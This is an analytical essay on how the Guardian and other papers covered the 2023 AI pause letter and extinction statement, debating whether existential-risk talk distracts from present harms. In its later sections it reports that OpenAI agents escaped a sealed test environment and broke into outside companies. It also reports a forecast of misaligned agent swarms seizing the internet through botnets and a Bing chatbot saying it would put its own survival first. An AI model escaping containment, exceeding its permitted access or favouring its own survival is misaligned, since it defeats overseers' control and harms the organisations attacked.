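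When asked why she had signed neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement, she questioned the signatories' good faith. She argued that they were "the people who could actually pause it if they wanted to", by shutting down data centres or becoming whistleblowers. She compared them to a president who says somebody should issue an executive order.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had made a more careful version of this argument in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* on the day of the extinction statement. They argued that if the industry leaders who signed believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, those leaders should shut their data centres and hand everything over to governments. But they thought most signatories expected the danger to be some way off, in which case more urgent harms should come first.

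Whittaker's charge fits some signatories much better than others. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei ran leading laboratories and signed the extinction-risk statement in May, but none of them had signed the pause letter. Most of the people who signed that letter did not control a data centre they could shut down.

For those who did, the usual defence is that a company that stops alone loses customers while its rivals build the dangerous system anyway. In March, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the pause "sort of a collective action problem", as Fortune (2023) reported. Hinton said that if the research did not happen in America, it would happen in China. Nobody put this argument to Whittaker in her interview. Guardian readers met it in September, in the paper's interview with Tegmark.

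Pichai had an obvious interest in saying so. Tegmark did not, though he was relaying what corporate leaders had told him in private.

Whittaker was right that a company could stop without waiting for the others, as OpenAI did in part in 2026. In July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer in 2023. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the company also deactivated the unreleased research model involved. But the pause covered only parts of OpenAI's development of its most advanced models, and in September the company released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios' *Labs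 are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported as a major advance.

Amodei and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement that July asking the American government to help build the means for a coordinated slowdown. The signatories cited competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. The defence therefore answers the accusation of bad faith, because a person can sincerely fear a race while taking part in it. But it does not excuse company heads from easier steps, such as publicly promising to stop if their rivals did.

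### Testing the distraction argument

Mitchell's and Whittaker's objections rest on the distraction argument, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument formally. The first premise is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects distract from harms happening now.

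Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of existential risk had caused the boom in investment. ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of existential risk. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Their co-author Risto Uuk worked for the Future of Life Institute, so the group was not neutral. The lack of evidence for an effect also does not show that there was none.

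Some company leaders also made the distraction argument, which is a further difficulty for Whittaker's version, in which the fear suits the companies. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called debating extinction "an absurd use of our time", and Nick Clegg of Meta wanted the focus to be on current problems.

The best direct test is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines and opening passages about existential threats from AI. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New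 York Times so that style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised the rating of AI's capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference was just short of statistical significance after adjustment and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate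 harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes readers stop caring about bias or disinformation. But a person can rate two dangers highly at once, while an editor has only one front page and a legislature has limited time. Reading five headlines once also can't reproduce the effect of months of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open how institutions set agendas, fund research and direct regulators' attention.

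Governments addressed both present harms and existential risk in 2023. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI in October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the British AI safety summit in November, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that present harms were better handled through existing international processes and national policy.

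No comparable test exists for newsrooms, but Paul's report suggests how both effects could occur together. The pause letter brought AI-ethics researchers publicity by making Mitchell, Gebru, Bender and Dori-Hacohen newsworthy that weekend, but the publicity went mainly to their quarrel with the letter. The report mentions racist and sexist bias in a single clause and gives none of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper's findings.

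## The editorials and signed columns

The Guardian published its own opinion on 7 April, six days after Kari Paul's report on the critics, in an editorial headed "The Guardian view on regulating AI: it won't wait, so governments can't" (The Guardian, 2023). In the subheading, the paper argued that relying on developers to police themselves was not enough.

### The editorial of 7 April 2023

The six-paragraph editorial mentioned the pause letter in one sentence. The leader writer cited it as proof of alarm "within the industry itself", then mentioned Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. Some signatories did work in the industry, but the heads of the leading laboratories did not sign. The phrase "more than 1,000 experts" repeated the inflated count in the Guardian's revised news report.

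The leader writer also dated the letter to "this month", although it came out at the end of March, but the mistake does not affect the argument. Further down, the writer correctly dated the UK white paper to "last month", and Alex Hern had reported on both in a single article on 29 March. Perhaps somebody drafted the paragraph on the letter before the month ended.

The Guardian thought OpenAI was unlikely to agree to voluntary restraints "spurned by competitors". The Future of Life Institute had asked for a joint pause for the same reason. The paper mentioned the request for governments to step in but offered no view on a moratorium. It called for regulation instead, while conceding that full-scale legislation "will take time".

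That leaves a gap, because the institute proposed the moratorium in response to how slow lawmaking is. The editorial offers only partial substitutes, neither of which would have stopped a company from training a larger model. Some people wanted American regulators to make more use of their existing powers, and Germany might follow Italy in blocking ChatGPT over data security.

The paper then sided with the letter's critics. It credited them with the distraction argument, that focusing on "apocalyptic scenarios" overlooks "the pressing ethical challenges that are already evident". Its examples were fabricated articles and citations, false AI claims that could end up in court, unaccountable decisions that entrench discrimination, and creative workers who might lose their living to systems built from their own past work.

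This charge, like Margaret Mitchell's, applies better to discrimination than to disinformation, which the letter had raised. It also applies to the unpaid use of creative work, which the letter does not mention.

The rest of the editorial is mostly about governments. The leader writer saw a dilemma in open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. It could balance the power of large companies, but would make threats to public security harder to tackle. The writer said that China had led the drive to regulate, without democratic scrutiny and with priorities that democracies mostly do not share. The European Union's AI act would prohibit some systems, the writer added, but its drafters were struggling to keep up with the technology.

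The leader writer criticised Britain most harshly. The white paper offered regulators no extra resources, and the writer called it "laughable" to allow overtasked bodies such as the Health and Safety Executive 12 months to write guidance. The writer added that the government seemed to believe Britain would gain by leading "a race to the bottom". The phrase here means competition between countries to regulate least, whereas Max Tegmark used it in the Guardian that September to mean competition between companies.

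The editorial neither endorses nor rejects the pause. A writer who expects no pause can reasonably focus on legislation, and most of the early signatories who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec did not expect one. But the Guardian answered only whether companies would agree to stop, not whether they should.

### The Irish Times and the case for a pause

The Irish Times had answered the second question a week earlier. Its editorial of 31 March, headed "time to pause", begins with the rules for robots that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov devised in 1942. After summarising the letter, the leader writer said of its authors, "And they are right." Those words follow a passage about new regulators and about developing powerful AI only once its effects are likely to be good, but the headline extends the approval to the pause.

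The reason given was that an industry "driven solely by commercial imperatives" cannot be trusted to regulate itself, which is almost exactly the Guardian's subheading. Both newspapers distrusted the companies for the same reason, but one concluded that the companies should stop and the other that parliaments should act faster.

Timing probably accounts for some of the difference. Reuters published the critics' objections on the same day as the Irish Times editorial, which mentions none of them. The editorial names the same three entrepreneurs as Hern's report, so its writer may have relied on that report, which included no criticism of the letter. By 7 April the Guardian's leader writer could read the critics' objections in the Guardian itself.

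### Existential risk in later editorials

The Guardian's editorials took existential risk more seriously as 2023 went on. On 1 November, as the British AI safety summit opened, the paper accepted that there was a "credible risk of existential calamity" but was impatient with fretting about it. In late December it judged such a disaster unlikely but worth taking seriously, and considered tackling bias more urgent.

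The November and December positions are compatible, since a credible risk can also be a small one. Both differ from the April editorial, which treated existential risk only as a distraction from better subjects. By the end of the year the Guardian considered it a real danger, though it still ranked it below present harms.

That ranking depends on what makes a task urgent. Bias is already hurting people, so work on it can help now. But an unlikely disaster may need early attention if precautions take years to build, or if there is only one chance to prevent it. James Koppel, the signatory who thought a 1% chance of extinction was reason enough to stop at GPT-4, could have agreed with the Guardian that the risk was low and still rejected its priorities.

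In 2025 the paper wrote more about who would profit from AI. In January The Guardian (2025) supported public investment in AI but warned that ministers "must not become boosters" for an industry that does harm as well as good. In September The Guardian (2025) discussed a manifesto from the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, and argued that people affected by AI at work should have a greater say in how it changes their jobs. It warned in the subheading that Britain risked handing its "digital destiny" to Silicon Valley.

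The Guardian (2026) returned to AI safety on 15 February 2026 with an editorial about safety researchers leaving AI companies. In April 2023 the paper had complained that big technology firms were "slashing ethics staff". The people leaving in 2026 worked in a different field, closer to the concerns of the extinction statement, but the paper used their departures to repeat its argument that companies will not restrain themselves. In the headline it blamed the pursuit of profit. In the subheading it repeated its 2023 call for governments to regulate, this time "before the tech becomes too big to fail". "Too big to fail" was used in the 2008 financial crisis for banks that governments dared not let collapse.

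No Guardian editorial has been found on the extinction statement or on the autumn 2026 calls to slow AI development. Other writers responded to those calls with an argument similar to the Guardian's from 2023. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Dario Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

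### The December 2023 claims and the evidence of 2026

The December editorial also claimed that AI tools only follow instructions, which is hard to reconcile with The Guardian's later journalism. On 23 April 2026, The Guardian (2026) described Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had decided not to release publicly. Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws, and could in principle link them together to take over major operating systems and web browsers. The 2026 editorial said Mythos did this "autonomously", by writing code and obtaining privileges, and compared it to a burglar able to enter any building and empty every safe.

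A defender of the December claim could reply that people had still set Mythos its task, and that its autonomy lay in choosing the steps. That is a fair reading of the word, but the claim is then little comfort, because a capable system told to find flaws still decides a great deal for itself.

The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to explain away. Riemer and Peter (2026) report in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that the two OpenAI models responsible were taking an internal cybersecurity test at the time. Riemer and Peter wrote the article to dispute Altman's grand claims for AI, so they had little reason to exaggerate the models' abilities. OpenAI had set the test, but it had also sealed the environment and the models left it anyway, so the statement that AI tools only follow instructions was wrong about these two.

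The December editorial's judgment that existential disaster is unlikely is much harder to check. In an essay on slowing down, which Downes (2026) quotes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, "could have caused catastrophic damage". Misaligned agents pursue ends that their developers did not intend. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Downes doubted that Amodei's proposals would address the danger.

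Damage on that scale would be a catastrophe but not an extinction, and it is only a forecast by the head of an AI company. The incidents of 2026 don't show whether the chance of human extinction is low, but they remove one reason for thinking it is, which is that machines do only what people have told them to do. They have no bearing on whether bias is urgent.

Private power was again the main theme of the Mythos editorial. Anthropic had named 40 organisations as partners to repair flaws before attackers could use them, and all were American. Outside the US, the company had shared the model only with Britain. The Guardian (2026) asked in its headline who controls the internet and acknowledged in the subheading that the technology could strengthen defences as well as attacks.

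### Russell's case for the letter

The opinion pages printed a wider range of views than the editorials. Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter, wrote the first of three columns from spring 2023. It appeared on 2 April, five days before the editorial.

CHAI's *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023), a notice from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, summarises the argument. It says that companies had released systems with abilities beyond human capacity, so hundreds of prominent AI researchers had signed the letter after the launch of GPT-4. It adds that governments would have to step in if large technology companies refused to see the risks. "Hundreds" of researchers was more careful than the editorial's thousand experts. John Naughton was also careful in *Careful what you wish for* (2023), a May article in The Guardian Weekly, which put the total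 at more than 27,000 people, "including many who are knowledgeable about the technology".

Russell and the leader writer both wanted governments to act, but for different purposes. Russell defended the pause letter, which the editorial used mainly as evidence of alarm.

### Freedland's fear and its shortened version

Jonathan Freedland, a regular columnist, wrote about AI in late May, a few days before the extinction statement. He opened with a transcript in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Freedland distrusted his own revulsion because new technologies often frighten people, and he mentioned that scientists had used AI to discover a new antibiotic. He was persuaded by experts' alarm, writing that "Those who know it best fear it most" and citing Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google and the pause letter.

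Freedland mistakenly wrote that the letter's signatories included "the people behind ChatGPT". Musk, who signed the letter, had co-founded OpenAI, but Altman's signature was one of the fakes. The error was substantial and favoured Freedland's argument, which relies on the fears of insiders. Days later Altman did sign a warning, the extinction statement, so the insiders' fear was real, though Freedland had cited the wrong document as evidence of it.

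Freedland explained how software could lead to mass death, which the news reports had not done. He relayed an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, that an AI confined to the internet could build artificial life forms by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. Freedland also described nearer dangers, including a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon that had briefly sent the American stock market down.

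He cited three precedents against fatalism: the laws that stopped human cloning, the control of chemical weapons, and the international order built around nuclear arms. He suggested limiting computing power and training data, withholding biotechnological and nuclear knowledge from AI, and requiring chatbots always to identify themselves. The precedents show that governments can restrain a technology, but they are weaker evidence that governments can do so quickly, or when private companies are competing to sell it.

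The Guardian Weekly, the group's international magazine, reprinted Freedland's column on 2 June as *The chilling battle with AI*. Cuts for length made its tone more alarmed. They removed his joke that it might take six months just to organise a meeting about a six-month moratorium, his admission that the control of chemical weapons was imperfect, and his warning to himself about judging AI by a feeling of disgust. The magazine also cut two references to present harms: 55,000 planned redundancies at the telecoms company BT and the ownership rights of people whose work AI systems absorb. It kept the error about ChatGPT.

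### Floreani's objection

Samantha Floreani's column appeared on 30 May, the same day as the extinction statement, but does not mention it. She had probably finished writing before the statement came out and was responding to the general mood of that spring. Floreani argued that predictions of doom worked as marketing for AI. She wrote that fear of a future superintelligence let firms such as OpenAI pose as responsible guardians and welcome regulation as long as it left their current business alone.

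Her evidence came mostly from more mundane systems than chatbots. Automated decisions affected people's access to housing, welfare and insurance, facial recognition intensified policing, and recommendation engines led users towards extreme material. She also noted that people were already promoting GPT-4 as a way for debt collectors to automate intimidation. She objected to Hinton's remark that the concerns of Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker were less "existential" than his own. She replied that AI did pose an existential threat to many people, "just not people they care about". She deliberately stretched the word well beyond human extinction to ask whose survival counts.

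Floreani also wrote that GPT-4 was not intelligent and that researchers were "nowhere near" superintelligence. Three years later, Mythos finds and exploits software flaws on its own, which makes her claim about superintelligence look far too confident. Her argument about harm still holds, because software can discriminate without being intelligent.

### Who commissioned the columns

The columns by Russell, Freedland and Floreani may have come from different desks rather than from one editor planning a debate. Russell's appeared on a Sunday, so the Observer may have commissioned it. Freedland was a regular Guardian columnist. Floreani lived in Melbourne, and the Guardian's Australian edition may have asked her to write. The web page for her column had a link to Freedland's partway down.

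The Observer also published the sceptical side. On 11 June it ran a column by Malik under a headline about "fantasy fears", which he reposted as *Moral outsourcing from humans to machines* (Malik, 2023). The column began with Randal Quran Reid, a young Black man arrested in Georgia for thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. Reid spent six days in jail while his family paid for lawyers.

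Editors on these desks were willing to print opposite answers to the same question. Readers cannot tell from the columns which articles the editors turned down, whether any of them agreed with what they printed, or what the paper's own opinion was. The Guardian published Russell's defence of the letter and then declined to endorse the pause. It published the fears of Freedland, one of its best-known writers, seven weeks after warning against a focus on apocalyptic scenarios.

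RealClearPolitics' *Trust Me, Big Tech Has Stopped Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2026) lists a later Guardian opinion piece, published anonymously on 26 November 2026. Its summary begins "We're developing the most powerful tech in history", so the author apparently worked in the industry. The summary accuses companies of sidelining trust, safeguarding and privacy for profit. Anonymity may have protected the author's job, but it also kept readers from checking the author's knowledge and interests, as they could with Russell. The piece was still one insider's opinion rather than an editorial.
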